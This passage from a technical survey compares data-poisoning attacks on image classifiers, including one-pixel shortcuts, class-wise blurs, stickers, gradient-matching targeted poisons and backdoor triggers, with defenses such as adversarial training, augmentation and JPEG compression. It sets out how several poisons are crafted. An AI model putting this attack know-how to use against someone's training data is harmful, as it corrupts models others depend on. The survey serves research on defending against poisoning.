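| Error-minimizing noise | 0.03 | 1.49 |
| REM | 0.03 | 1.32 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 0.68 | 1.07 |
| Class-wise blur (CUDA) | 0.54 | 6.63 |

### One-pixel shortcuts

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, choose one position and one colour for each class and paint that pixel in every training image of the class. They try all 1,024 positions and the eight colours whose red, green and blue values are each 0 or 255. For each of these 8,192 combinations, they calculate how much the pixel would change in each image, $d(x)$, summed over the three colour channels. They then pick the combination with the highest value of

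$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[d(x)]}{\mathrm{Var}[d(x)]}$$

where the mean and variance run over the images of the class. This favours a change that is large and about the same size in every image. If the top of most ship photographs is bright sky, for example, a black pixel there would score well. The search takes about 30 seconds and needs no crafting model.

Standard training on these images gave a clean accuracy of 15.56%, compared with 94.01% when training on clean data. Adversarial training at 8/255 gave an even lower accuracy of 11.08%, compared with 82.72% when training on clean data. The learner's perturbations probably obscure some of the photograph's content but barely change the painted pixel, which makes the pixel relatively more useful for classification.

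The pixel's position matters more than its colour. Standard training reached 46.22% accuracy when Wu and colleagues kept the position fixed for each class but chose the colour at random for each image, compared with 85.34% when they fixed the colour and varied the position. The random crops and flips normally used in training also move the pixel, but not enough to stop the network from using it.

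Adversarial training in an ℓ2 ball works much better for the learner:

| ℓ2 training radius | Clean data | One-pixel shortcut | Error-minimizing noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.68% | 43.26% | 71.00% |
| 1 | 82.58% | 50.29% | 81.75% |
| 2 | 73.45% | 73.70% | 74.51% |

At a radius of 2, the poison has no effect. Changing one pixel moves an image by at most 1.73 in ℓ2 distance, so every clean image is inside the learner's ball and the theorem applies again. But training with this radius lowers clean accuracy by about 20 points even without a poison.

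Data augmentation is a cheaper reply. Cutout blanks out a random square of each training image, which sometimes removes the painted pixel and forces the network to use the rest of the photograph. RandAugment applies random transformations to the whole image. Wu and colleagues tested both, and also tried them on a combined poison that adds the pixel to images with error-minimizing noise:

| Learner's method | Clean data | One-pixel shortcut | Combined poison |
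|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 94.77% | 61.68% | 24.38% |
| RandAugment | 94.91% | 71.18% | 39.62% |
| RandAugment and Cutout | 94.86% | 79.70% | 33.85% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training, 8/255 | 82.72% | 11.08% | 10.61% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training and RandAugment | 85.50% | 44.86% | 46.23% |

Painting more pixels also makes the poison harder to remove. With three pixels per image, RandAugment reached only 34.66%.

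The combined poison resists every method in this table, but Wu and colleagues did not test it against ℓ2 training. The poison can move an image by at most about 2.45 in ℓ2 distance, so training with a radius of that size would restore the guarantee but lower accuracy further.

### Class-wise blurring

*CUDA* describes a poison that blurs every image, using a different random filter for each class. For CIFAR-10, each filter is a 3-by-3 grid of weights. The attacker sets one random weight to 1 and draws the other eight between 0 and 0.3. Each new pixel value is a weighted sum of the old values around it, and the attacker then rescales the image so its largest value is 1. Poisoning all of CIFAR-10 takes 11 seconds.

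The blur itself does little harm. A network trained on images that all had the same blur reached 90.47% clean accuracy, but one trained with a different blur filter for each class reached only 18.48%. The second network had learned to recognize the filters. It correctly classified 99.91% of test images blurred with their own class's filter, but only 2.53% of those blurred with the next class's filter.

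A toy case with two Gaussian classes helps explain why. On clean data, both classes have the same spread and the best boundary between them is flat. Different blurs give the classes different spreads, so the best boundary for the blurred data is curved and can misclassify clean examples. The proof in *CUDA* does not involve adversarial training, so the evidence that the poison survives it is experimental.

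With ℓ∞ adversarial training on the blurred data, clean accuracy was 44.40% at a training radius of 4/255, compared with 89.51% for clean training data at the same radius. It fell to 32.85% at 8/255 and 19.32% at 16/255. Adversarial training normally lowers accuracy more at larger radii, which explains part of this decline, but a larger radius clearly doesn't help the learner. The blur also transfers well between networks. DenseNet-121, on which REM is largely ineffective, reached only 45.95% at 4/255.

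The poison is much less useful to someone who controls only part of the data. With 80% of CIFAR-10 blurred, adversarial training at 4/255 reached 84.34% accuracy, compared with 79.41% from training on the clean 20% alone.

Switching to an ℓ2 ball does not help the learner. Training with radii of 0.5 and 0.75 gave about 51% accuracy in both cases. The blur moves the average image by an ℓ2 distance of 6.63, and training with a radius of 2 already greatly reduces accuracy on clean data, so no practical ℓ2 radius would include the clean images.

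The researchers therefore tried a form of adversarial training designed for this poison. The learner searches for the filter that raises the loss most for each class, instead of adding noise. One of the filters in the search might approximately undo the blur, much as $-p$ removes additive noise. This training reached at most 46.21%. The researchers attribute the failure to the learner not knowing the secret filters. But the learner could choose each filter weight anywhere between −5 and 5, which allows filters that badly damage the images. The worst-case loss is then probably high whatever the network learns, so it guarantees little. With a weaker blur, the same method reached about 78%, so training against filters could work in principle.

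Several simpler defenses also failed. Clean accuracy was 20.12% with greyscale images, 25.80% with Cutout, and at most 13.37% when the learner added its own random blurs.

Kim and Sandoval-Segura did much better by sharpening the images and then removing their finest detail. Their sharpening filter exaggerates differences between neighbouring pixels, with random weights so that images of the same class are sharpened differently. They then split each image into coarse and fine patterns and kept only the coarsest ones. The best results came from keeping 30% of the patterns on CIFAR-10 and 5% on the larger ImageNet images. The table shows clean accuracy after standard training on the blurred images:

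| Treatment of the blurred images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.25% | 2.68% |
| Random sharpening | 29.01% | 6.34% |
| Removing fine detail | 37.48% | 40.84% |
| Fixed sharpening, then removing fine detail | 72.60% | 42.58% |
| Random sharpening, then removing fine detail | 78.53% | 43.08% |

On CIFAR-10, random weights add only six points over fixed ones, so sharpening and filtering together account for most of the recovery. On the ImageNet subset, the treatment is only about four points better than adversarial training, and accuracy stays far below the 81.76% reached with clean data.

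### Small stickers

Zhang and colleagues (2023), who also study targeted poisoning, recommend that the attacker use a different kind of ball from the learner's. They limit how many pixels the attacker changes, but not the size of each change. Their poison is a visible square sticker that covers 3% of each image, in the upper left. The attacker alternates between training a crafting model on the stickered images and changing the stickers to lower the model's loss. The crafting model needs no adversarial training, so the process takes half an hour, versus 32 hours for REM on the same hardware.

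The results are averages of five runs on CIFAR-10. REM's poison radius was 8/255.

| ℓ∞ training radius | Clean data | REM | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 88.78% | 51.42% | 70.30% |
| 8/255 | 81.45% | 83.68% | 63.69% |
| 12/255 | 72.26% | 74.08% | 66.02% |
| 16/255 | 62.01% | 63.58% | 60.40% |

At 8/255, the stickers lower clean accuracy by almost 18 points, while REM doesn't lower it. Each poison lowers robust accuracy by 12 points. The stickers have little effect at 16/255, although an ℓ∞ radius near that size gives the learner no guarantee against them.

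A sticker of about 30 pixels does less damage than a single painted pixel, which may be partly because the researchers measured accuracy differently. Zhang and colleagues report the best test accuracy during training, because they found that accuracy collapses later and that a learner could avoid this by stopping early. Wu and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, until the network fitted nearly all the poisoned images. A learner who has some clean validation images and stops early might therefore get more than 11% accuracy on one-pixel shortcuts. The designs also differ, since the painted pixel has a different position for each class, while all the stickers are in the same area.

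The stickers survived random crops and flips, as well as two other variants of ℓ∞ adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues left ℓ2 training to future work and did not test the obvious defense of cutting off or painting over the corner with the sticker. A learner who looks at the images can see the sticker, and removing it would sacrifice little of most photographs.

### Noise plus a colour shift

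DUNE, a poison from Wang, Zhang and colleagues' *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026), combines ordinary ℓ∞ noise of radius 8/255 with a colour shift. The shift adds one constant to all the red values in an image, another to the green values and another to the blue values. Every image of a class gets the same three constants.

DUNE adds noise and a colour shift to each image, both optimized to make the image look like a fixed wrong class to five checkpoints from one ResNet-18's training. PGD finds the noise, and a gradient-free search finds the constants for the colour shift, with penalties for changing the image too visibly. One penalty starts when the typical change exceeds about 25 levels. DUNE therefore falls outside the usual ℓ∞ ball mainly because its changes are large, as ADVIN's are, since a colour shift of 8 levels would still fit inside.

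Adversarial training on DUNE gave 24.96% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues do not state the norm or radius, but they probably used ℓ2 training with a radius of about 0.5, because their results for one-pixel shortcuts (40.28%), CUDA (49.32%) and error-minimizing noise (69.72%) are all within three points of earlier ℓ2 results at that radius. ℓ∞ training on one-pixel shortcuts had given only 11.08%. DUNE's result is therefore weak evidence about ℓ∞ adversarial training, although a learner with a radius of 8/255 could not fully undo a 25-level colour shift either.

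Wang and colleagues also tested the noise and the colour shift separately:

| Poison | Adversarial training | Standard training on greyscale images |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 77.50% | 9.82% |
| Colour shift only | 28.96% | 64.44% |
| Both | 24.41% | 11.85% |

The colour shift provides nearly all the resistance to adversarial training, and the noise provides the resistance to greyscale conversion.

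A learner can remove a constant colour shift by subtracting each channel's average from every image. Wang and colleagues tried this kind of normalization together with JPEG compression, and accuracy rose to 67.97%. They did not combine it with adversarial training. Since adversarial training reached 77.50% on the noise alone, the combination might remove most of DUNE's effect.

### Which designs survive other defenses?

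Wang and colleagues compared three of these poisons under several other defenses, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. "Pattern removal" fits a linear classifier to the poisoned images and deletes the patterns the classifier relies on. "Random matrix transformation" was designed to counter poisons that blur images.

| Learner's method | One-pixel shortcut | CUDA | DUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 25.32% | 25.48% | 13.26% |
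| Greyscale images | 27.33% | 22.89% | 10.18% |
| Augmentations chosen to raise the loss | 46.55% | 40.78% | 19.55% |
| Pattern removal | 88.98% | 28.66% | 12.81% |
| Random matrix transformation | 79.09% | 72.02% | 19.21% |

One-pixel shortcuts and CUDA each fail against at least one of these defenses. DUNE, the newest of the three, survives all of them, but the defenses were designed before it existed. CUDA also survived every defense in its original paper, but Kim and Sandoval-Segura later found one that worked against it on CIFAR-10.

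### Does adversarial training fail, or only the choice of norm?

One-pixel shortcuts provide the strongest evidence that adversarial training fails because of the choice of norm. Training on them reaches 11% accuracy with an ℓ∞ ball but matches the clean-data result with a large enough ℓ2 ball. Tao and colleagues similarly found that adversarial training worked on handwritten digits once the learner could alter the digits freely. In both cases, the learner succeeded by training against a set of altered images that included the clean one, as the theorem requires.

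However, a learner has to choose that set without knowing the poison, and a set broad enough to cover many poisons also lowers accuracy on clean data. For CUDA, nobody has shown a set that includes the clean images and still lets the network learn from them. Until someone does, it is fair to say that CUDA defeats adversarial training in practice, though other defenses can recover much of the accuracy on CIFAR-10.

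The choice of defense also depends on the learner's purpose. A learner who only wants high clean accuracy can drop ℓ∞ training and use augmentation or filtering instead. If the model must withstand ℓ∞ attacks at test time, the learner can't simply switch to another norm and has to remove the poison first or train against both kinds of change. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an arms race in which the attacker can at least make defense harder, for example by poisoning different parts of a dataset in different ways.

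## Targeted and backdoor poisons under adversarial training

Targeted and backdoor attacks aim to cause errors on chosen inputs rather than reduce overall accuracy. A targeted attacker might want the model to classify one unmodified test photograph of a frog as a truck. A backdoor attacker adds a trigger, such as a small checkerboard, to some training images labelled with a target class, and can later add it to any test image to make the model predict that class. Both kinds of poison can be clean-label, meaning all the images keep their correct labels. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker also relabels images.

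Most of the experiments below poison between 0.5% and 5% of the training images. This is small compared with the attacks described so far, but may still be more than a real attacker can manage. *SAGE* (2026) cites a finding that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale dataset by buying expired domains, a share equivalent to five CIFAR-10 training images.

The theorem of Tao and colleagues offers little protection here because it bounds an average. Even a guarantee of 99% clean accuracy would allow 100 mistakes on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and a targeted attacker needs only one. The theorem doesn't cover images with a trigger, because they are not clean. It also assumes correct labels, which excludes dirty-label attacks.

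### A targeted attack on adversarial training

The easiest way to make a model classify a particular photograph of a frog as a truck would be to add the photograph to the training set with the label "truck". A clean-label attacker can't mislabel images, but can imitate the effect. When a network trains on an image, the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters determines how the parameters change. The Witches' Brew attack perturbs other, correctly labelled images until their gradients point in the same direction as the gradient of the mislabelled frog. Training on these images then changes the parameters much as training on the mislabelled frog would have.

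This technique, gradient matching, fails against adversarial training because the learner perturbs each poisoned image first, which changes its gradient. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues adapted it in two ways. They adversarially train the crafting model, and they add a term to the objective for each poisoned image:

$$\min_{\|p\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_p} \; D\big(\nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x_{\text{tar}}), y_{\text{adv}}),\; \nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x+p), y)\big) \;-\; \lambda\, L(f_\theta(x+p), y)$$

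Here $x_{\text{tar}}$ is the target image, $y_{\text{adv}}$ is the wrong label, and $D$ is small when the two gradients point the same way. The last term raises the loss on the poisoned image. If the loss is already close to its maximum, the learner's perturbation should change the image very little, so the two gradients should still match. This argument is heuristic, since its derivation uses the triangle inequality, which doesn't hold for the cosine measure Zhang and colleagues suggest for $D$.

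They poisoned 4% of CIFAR-10 and 0.5% of Tiny-ImageNet with a poison radius of 16/255. For each dataset, they chose ten targets and adversarially trained four ResNet-18s on each poisoned set. The table shows how often the model gave the unmodified target the attacker's label. It also includes their test of standard training on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Learner's method | Witches' Brew | Adapted attack |
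|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard training | 95.0% | 40.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training, 2/255 | 0.0% | 62.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Adversarial training, 2/255 | 32.5% | 97.5% |

The adaptation clearly matters, and it makes the poison weaker against standard training, as with EntF.

These results are weak evidence about adversarial training at the usual radius of 8/255, because the poison radius was eight times the training radius and Zhang and colleagues did not test a larger training radius. The poisoned share of the training set is small, but all the poisoned images come from one class. They make up 40% of that class on CIFAR-10 and all of it on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The attack also transferred poorly, and it never succeeded on an unmodified target when the learner used a VGG-11 network.

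The attack succeeded more often when the learner trained for longer. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a single target, it failed in all eight runs at 40 epochs, succeeded in 62.5% of runs at 60, and succeeded in every run at 80. By 80 epochs, robust accuracy on test images had started to fall, a sign of overfitting, so stopping early would help the learner. Checking accuracy would not reveal the poison, because the accuracy curves for clean and poisoned data were almost identical.

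### Stickers that adversarial training makes stronger

The evidence on backdoors initially looks contradictory. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that adversarial training makes some backdoors much more effective. They put a small sticker in the bottom-right corner of some images of the target class and left the labels unchanged. The sticker covered 3 by 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 21 by 21 pixels on ImageNet. The training radius was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table shows how often the sticker made the model predict the target class:

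| Dataset and trigger | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, sticker | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| ImageNet, sticker | 3.9% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10, sticker | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, sticker on fewer images | 15.2% | 88.9% |
| CIFAR-10, single pixel | 31.1% | 69.8% |

Weng and colleagues report poisoning 5% of the training examples, or 1% in the fourth row. They may mean 5% of the target class, since a single ImageNet class is only about 0.1% of the dataset.

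Weng and colleagues explain the result with robust features. Like the painted pixel in one-pixel shortcuts, a high-contrast sticker survives the learner's perturbations. Since the labels are correct, a standard network can classify the stickered images from their faint patterns, so it relies less on the sticker. Weng and colleagues also tested a trigger that sets the blue values in a small region to zero, which is hard for a person to see. Adversarial training raised this trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. The trigger still counts as robust in ℓ∞ terms because it can change a blue value by far more than 8 levels.

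The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020) questions whether "trade-off" is the best description, and interprets the experiments as showing that robust models use different features and therefore learn triggers that consistently appear with one class. This narrower claim leaves open whether adversarial training also strengthens other kinds of trigger.

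### The trigger and the learner's perturbation

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, tested several triggers against several kinds of adversarial training. One trigger was a 3-by-3 checkerboard patch on 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, and another was a faint Hello Kitty picture blended into 5% of the images. Besides the usual ℓ∞ training, they tried spatial adversarial training, in which the learner raises the loss by moving pixels slightly instead of changing their values.

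| Trigger | Learner's method | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Standard training | 94.82% | 100% |
| Patch | ℓ∞ training, 12/255 | about 80% | 100% |
| Patch | ℓ∞ training, 16/255 | about 70% | close to 0% |
| Patch | Spatial training | 84.21% | 3.03% |
| Blended picture | Standard training | 94.50% | 98.47% |
| Blended picture | ℓ∞ training, 4/255 | 87.17% | 4.56% |

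Spatial training probably works against the patch because moving the pixels scrambles its checkerboard pattern. It works poorly against the blended-image attack, which still succeeded about 80% of the time.

ℓ∞ training did better against the blended picture than the theorem would suggest. The journal version of the paper gives the blend's strength as 10%, which can change a pixel value by up to 25 levels, while the learner could change it by only 4. The linear model used earlier may explain this. The learner chooses the most damaging direction for every pixel value, whereas the picture is fixed and many of its changes cancel out in the model's score. Random noise, which also lacks a chosen direction, helped the learner much less. At about the same clean accuracy, the attack still succeeded 56.86% of the time.

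Considering the trigger and the learner's perturbation together resolves most of the disagreement. Weng and colleagues mainly combined localized triggers with ℓ∞ training, and Gao and colleagues also found that ℓ∞ training at radii up to 12/255 strengthens patch triggers.

The two papers still disagree about larger radii. Gao and colleagues call the earlier findings incomplete for ignoring the effect of the radius, but Weng and colleagues reported a test at 16/255 in their supplement. In that test, the sticker succeeded 100% of the time and clean accuracy fell to 62.8%. The two papers used different networks and stickers, and possibly different shares of poisoned data, so a large radius may stop some stickers from working and not others. Changing the type of perturbation seems more reliable than increasing the radius, and it reduces accuracy less.

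A learner usually doesn't know the trigger, so Gao and colleagues combined spatial perturbations with ℓ∞ perturbations of 2/255. This lowered the success rates of all seven triggers in their CIFAR-10 comparison to below 6%. Average clean accuracy was 81.60%, about 13 points lower than with standard training. In the journal version, the combination only partly removed a trigger made of sine waves, and patches on 5% or 10% of the images also still had some effect.

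Gao and colleagues also tried to break adversarial training with an adaptive backdoor. They crafted the poisons with gradient matching and repeatedly retrained the crafting model adversarially. They added only small perturbations to 1% of the training images, and the trigger appeared only at test time. With a poison radius of 16/255, the attack succeeded 48.68% of the time against standard training but only 2.49% of the time against adversarial training at 8/255. They suspect the optimization problem was too hard to solve well, so a better attack may exist. A backdoor attacker also has a harder task than Zhang and colleagues had, because the trigger must work on many images.

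### Training on poisons instead of test-time attacks

Ordinary adversarial training prepares a model for perturbed test images. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* proposes preparing it for poisoned training data. For each batch, the learner does the following:

1. Put about three quarters of the images in a poison group and treat the rest as targets.
2. Choose a wrong label for the targets, usually the most common label in the poison group.
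3. Run five steps of a poisoning attack, such as gradient matching, on the poison group to push the current model toward giving the targets that label.
4. Train on both groups with their original labels.

The learner doesn't know the real attacker's target, so it trains with random targets. It can compute poisons on the model it is training, which gives it an advantage over the attacker, who must use a separate crafting model.

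The attackers in these tests knew about the defense and had trained their crafting models with the same method and settings. Letting them also include the defense's own perturbations while optimizing the poison weakened the attack. In 20 trials on CIFAR-10, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time without the defense and never with it. The success rate of MetaPoison, which approximates the bilevel problem more directly, fell from 69.5% to 10%. The defense lowered clean accuracy from 92.01% to 88.32% and lengthened training from 16 minutes to more than four hours.

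The researchers compared training on poisons with ordinary adversarial training in a setting where the learner retrains only a network's last layer and the attacker knows the other layers exactly. An attack that surrounds the target with poisoned images in feature space always worked on an undefended model. Ordinary adversarial training at 8/255 cut the attack's success rate to 5%, with 77.80% clean accuracy. Training on poisons cut it to 10%, with 88.64% clean accuracy. The two success rates differ by a single trial out of 20, so the main difference is the 11 points of clean accuracy. Two filters that remove suspicious images did better than both, with no successful attacks and over 91% accuracy, but the researchers supplied both filters with the number of poisoned images.

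The defense is weaker against patches. The researchers put a 4-by-4 patch on 5% of the CIFAR-10 images. Searching for the worst patch during training hardly helped. Pasting in patches from other training images worked best, lowering the success rate of a noisy checkerboard patch from 69.89% to 25.80% and that of a logo patch from 79.68% to 25.62%. Gao and colleagues later found this kind of augmentation far from satisfactory against dirty-label patches.

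Zhang and colleagues tested their adapted attack on ordinary adversarial training and two variants, but not on this defense. The defense also doesn't train the model on worst-case test images, so a learner who needs robust accuracy would have to add ordinary adversarial training.

### Newer backdoors and regularization

Results from 2025 are again mixed. In *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), a backdoor always worked under standard training once 5% of the data was poisoned. Adversarial training kept the backdoor's success rate at or below 5%, even when more of the data was poisoned. With 5% poisoned, the adversarially trained model's training error rose from 2% to 7%, which suggests it failed to fit the poisoned examples.

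*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes Grond, a backdoor whose trigger is a kind of adversarial perturbation. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 greatly increased robust accuracy but did not lower Grond's success rate on any of three networks. ℓ∞ training therefore doesn't remove every faint trigger spread over the whole image. Unlike a blended cartoon, an optimized trigger can push the model's score in a consistent direction. Grond also includes a step that hides the backdoor in the network's parameters, so it isn't a pure data-poisoning attack.

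Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studies a simpler defense that is closely related to adversarial training. For a small ℓ2 radius $\varepsilon$, the worst-case loss is approximately

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \;\approx\; L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_2$$

Adversarial training penalizes steep changes in the loss around each image. Granziol penalizes them directly by adding $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_2^2$ to the training loss. The supporting theory models very wide networks with kernel ridge regression, which predicts from similarities between examples. In this model, a larger $\kappa$ always reduces the capacity to fit the training data. The proof covers training error, not how much accuracy the learner loses on new images.

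The same theory shows why a learner can miss a backdoor by looking for unusual curvature in the loss. Let $r$ be the distance between a triggered test image and the poisoned training images, $\ell$ the distance over which the kernel treats images as similar, and $\Delta f$ the change that the poison causes in the model's output. The extra curvature is then

$$\frac{r^2}{\ell^4}\,(\Delta f)^2$$

If the triggered image is almost identical to the poisoned ones, $r$ and the curvature are both close to zero, but $\Delta f$ can still be large.

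Granziol tested the penalty on a 110-layer network with an L-shaped trigger on 2% of the training images:

| Penalty $\kappa$ | Accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.85% | 82.10% | 84.19% | 88.18% |
| 30,000 | 79.18% | 71.96% | 82.28% | 81.99% |
| 100,000 | 75.17% | 6.63% | 79.05% | 70.68% |

After 90 epochs, the strongest penalty nearly eliminates the backdoor. Longer training recovers about four points of accuracy, but the backdoor returns. Granziol argues that longer training improves the balance between safety and accuracy, but the gain is small, since the strongest penalty after 450 epochs gives almost the same accuracy and attack success as the middle one after 90. The claim that regularization and data augmentation together produce networks immune to data poisoning is therefore too strong.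 As in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a poison that looks harmless after a short training run can succeed after a longer one.

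## The attacks under common conditions

The papers that introduced these attacks used different radii, training schedules and measures of success, so their headline results are hard to compare. Zhu and colleagues tested ten of the attacks that aim to reduce clean accuracy under the same conditions, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a poison radius of 8/255 and varying only the learner's training radius.

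### Training radius

The table gives clean accuracy for six of the ten poisons:

| Poison | Standard training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.45% | 91.95% | 89.77% | 87.54% | 85.10% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 24.17% | 52.81% | 84.29% | 85.42% | 84.57% |
| Adversarial poison | 11.21% | 22.48% | 88.14% | 85.48% | 82.70% |
| REM | 22.94% | 30.64% | 39.45% | 81.91% | 85.99% |
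| SEM | 14.78% | 19.41% | 29.77% | 86.82% | 85.99% |
| EntF | 91.96% | 81.38% | 77.95% | 76.84% | 75.72% |
| MI-UE | 9.95% | 17.39% | 31.79% | 45.55% | 70.56% |

REM and SEM, which both use an adversarially trained crafting model, still work at 4/255 but lose most of their effect at 6/255. At 8/255, models trained on either poison do slightly better than models trained on clean data. EntF, which makes the classes harder to tell apart, barely affects standard training but lowers accuracy by nine points at 8/255. Only MI-UE greatly lowers accuracy in all five columns.

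A learner with some clean test images could train at all five settings and keep the best model. This would give between 85% and 92% accuracy on every poison in the table except MI-UE, where the best model reaches 70.56%. The hybrid version of EntF comes closest to MI-UE by this measure, with a best accuracy of 76.55% in Wen's tests. A learner who can't compare models would be safest at 8/255, where no poison in the table pushes accuracy below 70%.

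The MI-UE results should be treated with some caution because the attack's designers ran the test, and they know how to tune their own attack better than its rivals. The REM results are more reliable. Six papers, including the MI-UE paper, have measured REM at a training radius of 4/255 and found clean accuracies between 39% and 51%. Four have measured it at 8/255 and found accuracies between 82% and 86%.

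Results for the older poisons differ much more between papers at small training radii. At 2/255, error-minimizing noise left 53% accuracy in this test, 71% in Fu and colleagues' test and 87% in that of Liu and colleagues, who designed PIL. For adversarial poisons at the same radius, Zhu and colleagues measured 22% and Fu and colleagues 91%, possibly because they used different versions of the attack. A gap of ten or even twenty points between two attacks in different papers may therefore come from the training settings.

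ADVIN, which adds a wrong class's robust features to each image, doesn't fit in the table because its poison radius is 32/255. Wang and colleagues measured clean accuracies of 18.05% at a training radius of 2/255, 22.16% at 4/255 and 56.52% at 8/255. At 16/255, the poison hardly affects clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy from 52.54% to 44.25%. Training at 32/255 would meet the condition of Tao and colleagues' theorem, but it gives only 34.50% clean accuracy even on unpoisoned data.

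The table also leaves out robust accuracy. In tests by Tao and colleagues, REM removed almost as much robustness at 8/255 as hypocritical perturbations did, although it looks harmless at that radius in the table.

### When part of the data is clean

All these results are for attacks that perturb every training image. Several groups also tested poisoning only part of CIFAR-10. Comparing the resulting model with one trained on the clean part alone shows whether the learner gains anything from the poisoned images.

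The table gives results for three of the poisons when 20% of the images are clean. The hypocritical perturbations strengthen features of the right class and target robust accuracy. The researchers measured robust accuracy with 20 PGD steps.

| Poison and training radius | Measure | Clean 20% alone | Clean 20% and poisoned 80% | All images poisoned | All images clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REM, 4/255 | Clean accuracy | 79.41% | 88.09% | 48.16% | 89.51% |
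| REM, 2/255 | Clean accuracy | 83.37% | 82.98% | 30.69% | 92.37% |
| ADVIN, 8/255 | Clean accuracy | 73.98% | 80.57% | 56.52% | 85.14% |
| ADVIN, 8/255 | Robust accuracy | 35.15% | 37.92% | 0.57% | 51.71% |
| Hypocritical, 8/255 | Clean accuracy | 70.99% | 88.30% | 88.07% | 82.17% |
| Hypocritical, 8/255 | Robust accuracy | 37.99% | 43.66% | 37.61% | 50.63% |

Adding the poisoned images improves the learner's accuracy in every row except REM at 2/255, where adding 40,000 of them lowers it by 0.4 points. Fu and colleagues found equally small losses with 40% and 60% of the images poisoned, so adding them barely changes accuracy at this radius. On CIFAR-100, however, adding them at 2/255 raised accuracy from 47.99% to 52.33%.

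A small number of clean images can undo much of the damage. ADVIN leaves almost no robust accuracy when it covers the whole dataset, but including 10,000 clean images raises robust accuracy to 37.92%. REM at 4/255 loses nearly all its effect, and on CIFAR-100 the same mixture reached 63.05%, compared with 64.50% for clean data. This is probably because the network has to learn real features to classify the clean images, where the noise doesn't help, and can then use those features on the poisoned ones too. At 2/255, the noise is probably such an easy signal that the network keeps using it for the poisoned images and learns little else from them.

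In these results, a saboteur who adds poisoned images to someone else's dataset can improve the model. If the learner already has 10,000 clean images, adding 40,000 REM images raises accuracy by almost nine points at 4/255. Replacing clean images with poisoned ones does some harm. When 80% of the dataset is replaced, clean accuracy falls by 1.4 points with REM at 4/255, and robust accuracy falls by 7 points with hypocritical perturbations and almost 14 with ADVIN. In all three cases, deleting the clean images instead of replacing them would have done more damage. EntF is slightly better suited to sabotage, since in some of Wen's mixtures the model did worse with the poisoned images than without them.

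Data owners, by contrast, succeed if the learner gains nothing from their images. REM achieves this on CIFAR-10 when the learner trains with a radius of 2/255, but not 4/255. Owners can't know which radius a learner will use or how many clean images the learner has from other people.

A random mixture also poorly represents someone who protects only their own photographs, because the learner then has no clean images of that person but plenty of everyone else. Zhu and colleagues came closer to this situation by poisoning one class. On CIFAR-100, a standard network recognized 88% of the clean test images in that class after training on clean data, 12% when the class was poisoned with REM and 1% with MI-UE. With autoregressive noise, which is very effective when it covers the whole dataset, the network still recognized 90%. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, MI-UE lowered recognition of the poisoned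 class from 92% to 16%. It also lowered accuracy on the other 99 classes by almost eight points, although their training images were clean. These experiments used standard training, so they don't show whether one person's poisoned photographs would survive adversarial training.

### JPEG compression

A learner who doesn't need a robust model has options that take less compute than adversarial training. One is to save every training image as a very low-quality JPEG, then train normally.

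*Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) lists the steps of the compression. The encoder converts red, green and blue values into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and reduces the resolution of the colour channels. It then divides each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and writes each block as a weighted sum of 64 cosine patterns, from a flat one to a fine checkerboard. Finally, it divides each weight $c$ by a constant $q$ and rounds the result. The decoder can recover only

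$$\hat{c} = q \cdot \mathrm{round}(c/q)$$

The constants grow as the quality setting falls. With common encoders at quality 10, the constants for the brightness channel are at least 50, and those for the finest patterns are much larger.

Poison noise is small compared with these steps. Let $b$ be one of the cosine patterns, scaled so that its 64 squared values sum to 1. Noise $p$ of at most 8 levels per pixel changes the pattern's weight by

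$$\left|\sum_{j=1}^{64} b_j p_j\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_j b_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j p_j^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{64 \cdot 8^2} = 64$$

To change a weight by 64, the attacker would have to put all the noise into a single pattern. Noise spread evenly over all 64 patterns changes each weight by only about 8. If a clean block has a weight of 0 for some fine pattern, the noise raises it to about 8, and rounding with a step of 50 returns it to 0.

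Rounding can also enlarge the noise. A weight of 70 rounds to 50, but adding noise of 8 makes it 78, which rounds to 100. The photograph determines which weights lie close enough to a boundary for this to happen, so the errors differ from image to image and predict the label poorly. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) found evidence of this with poisons against image generators. Before compression, the changes to pixel values clustered around two values, and after compression at quality 25 they looked like random Gaussian noise.

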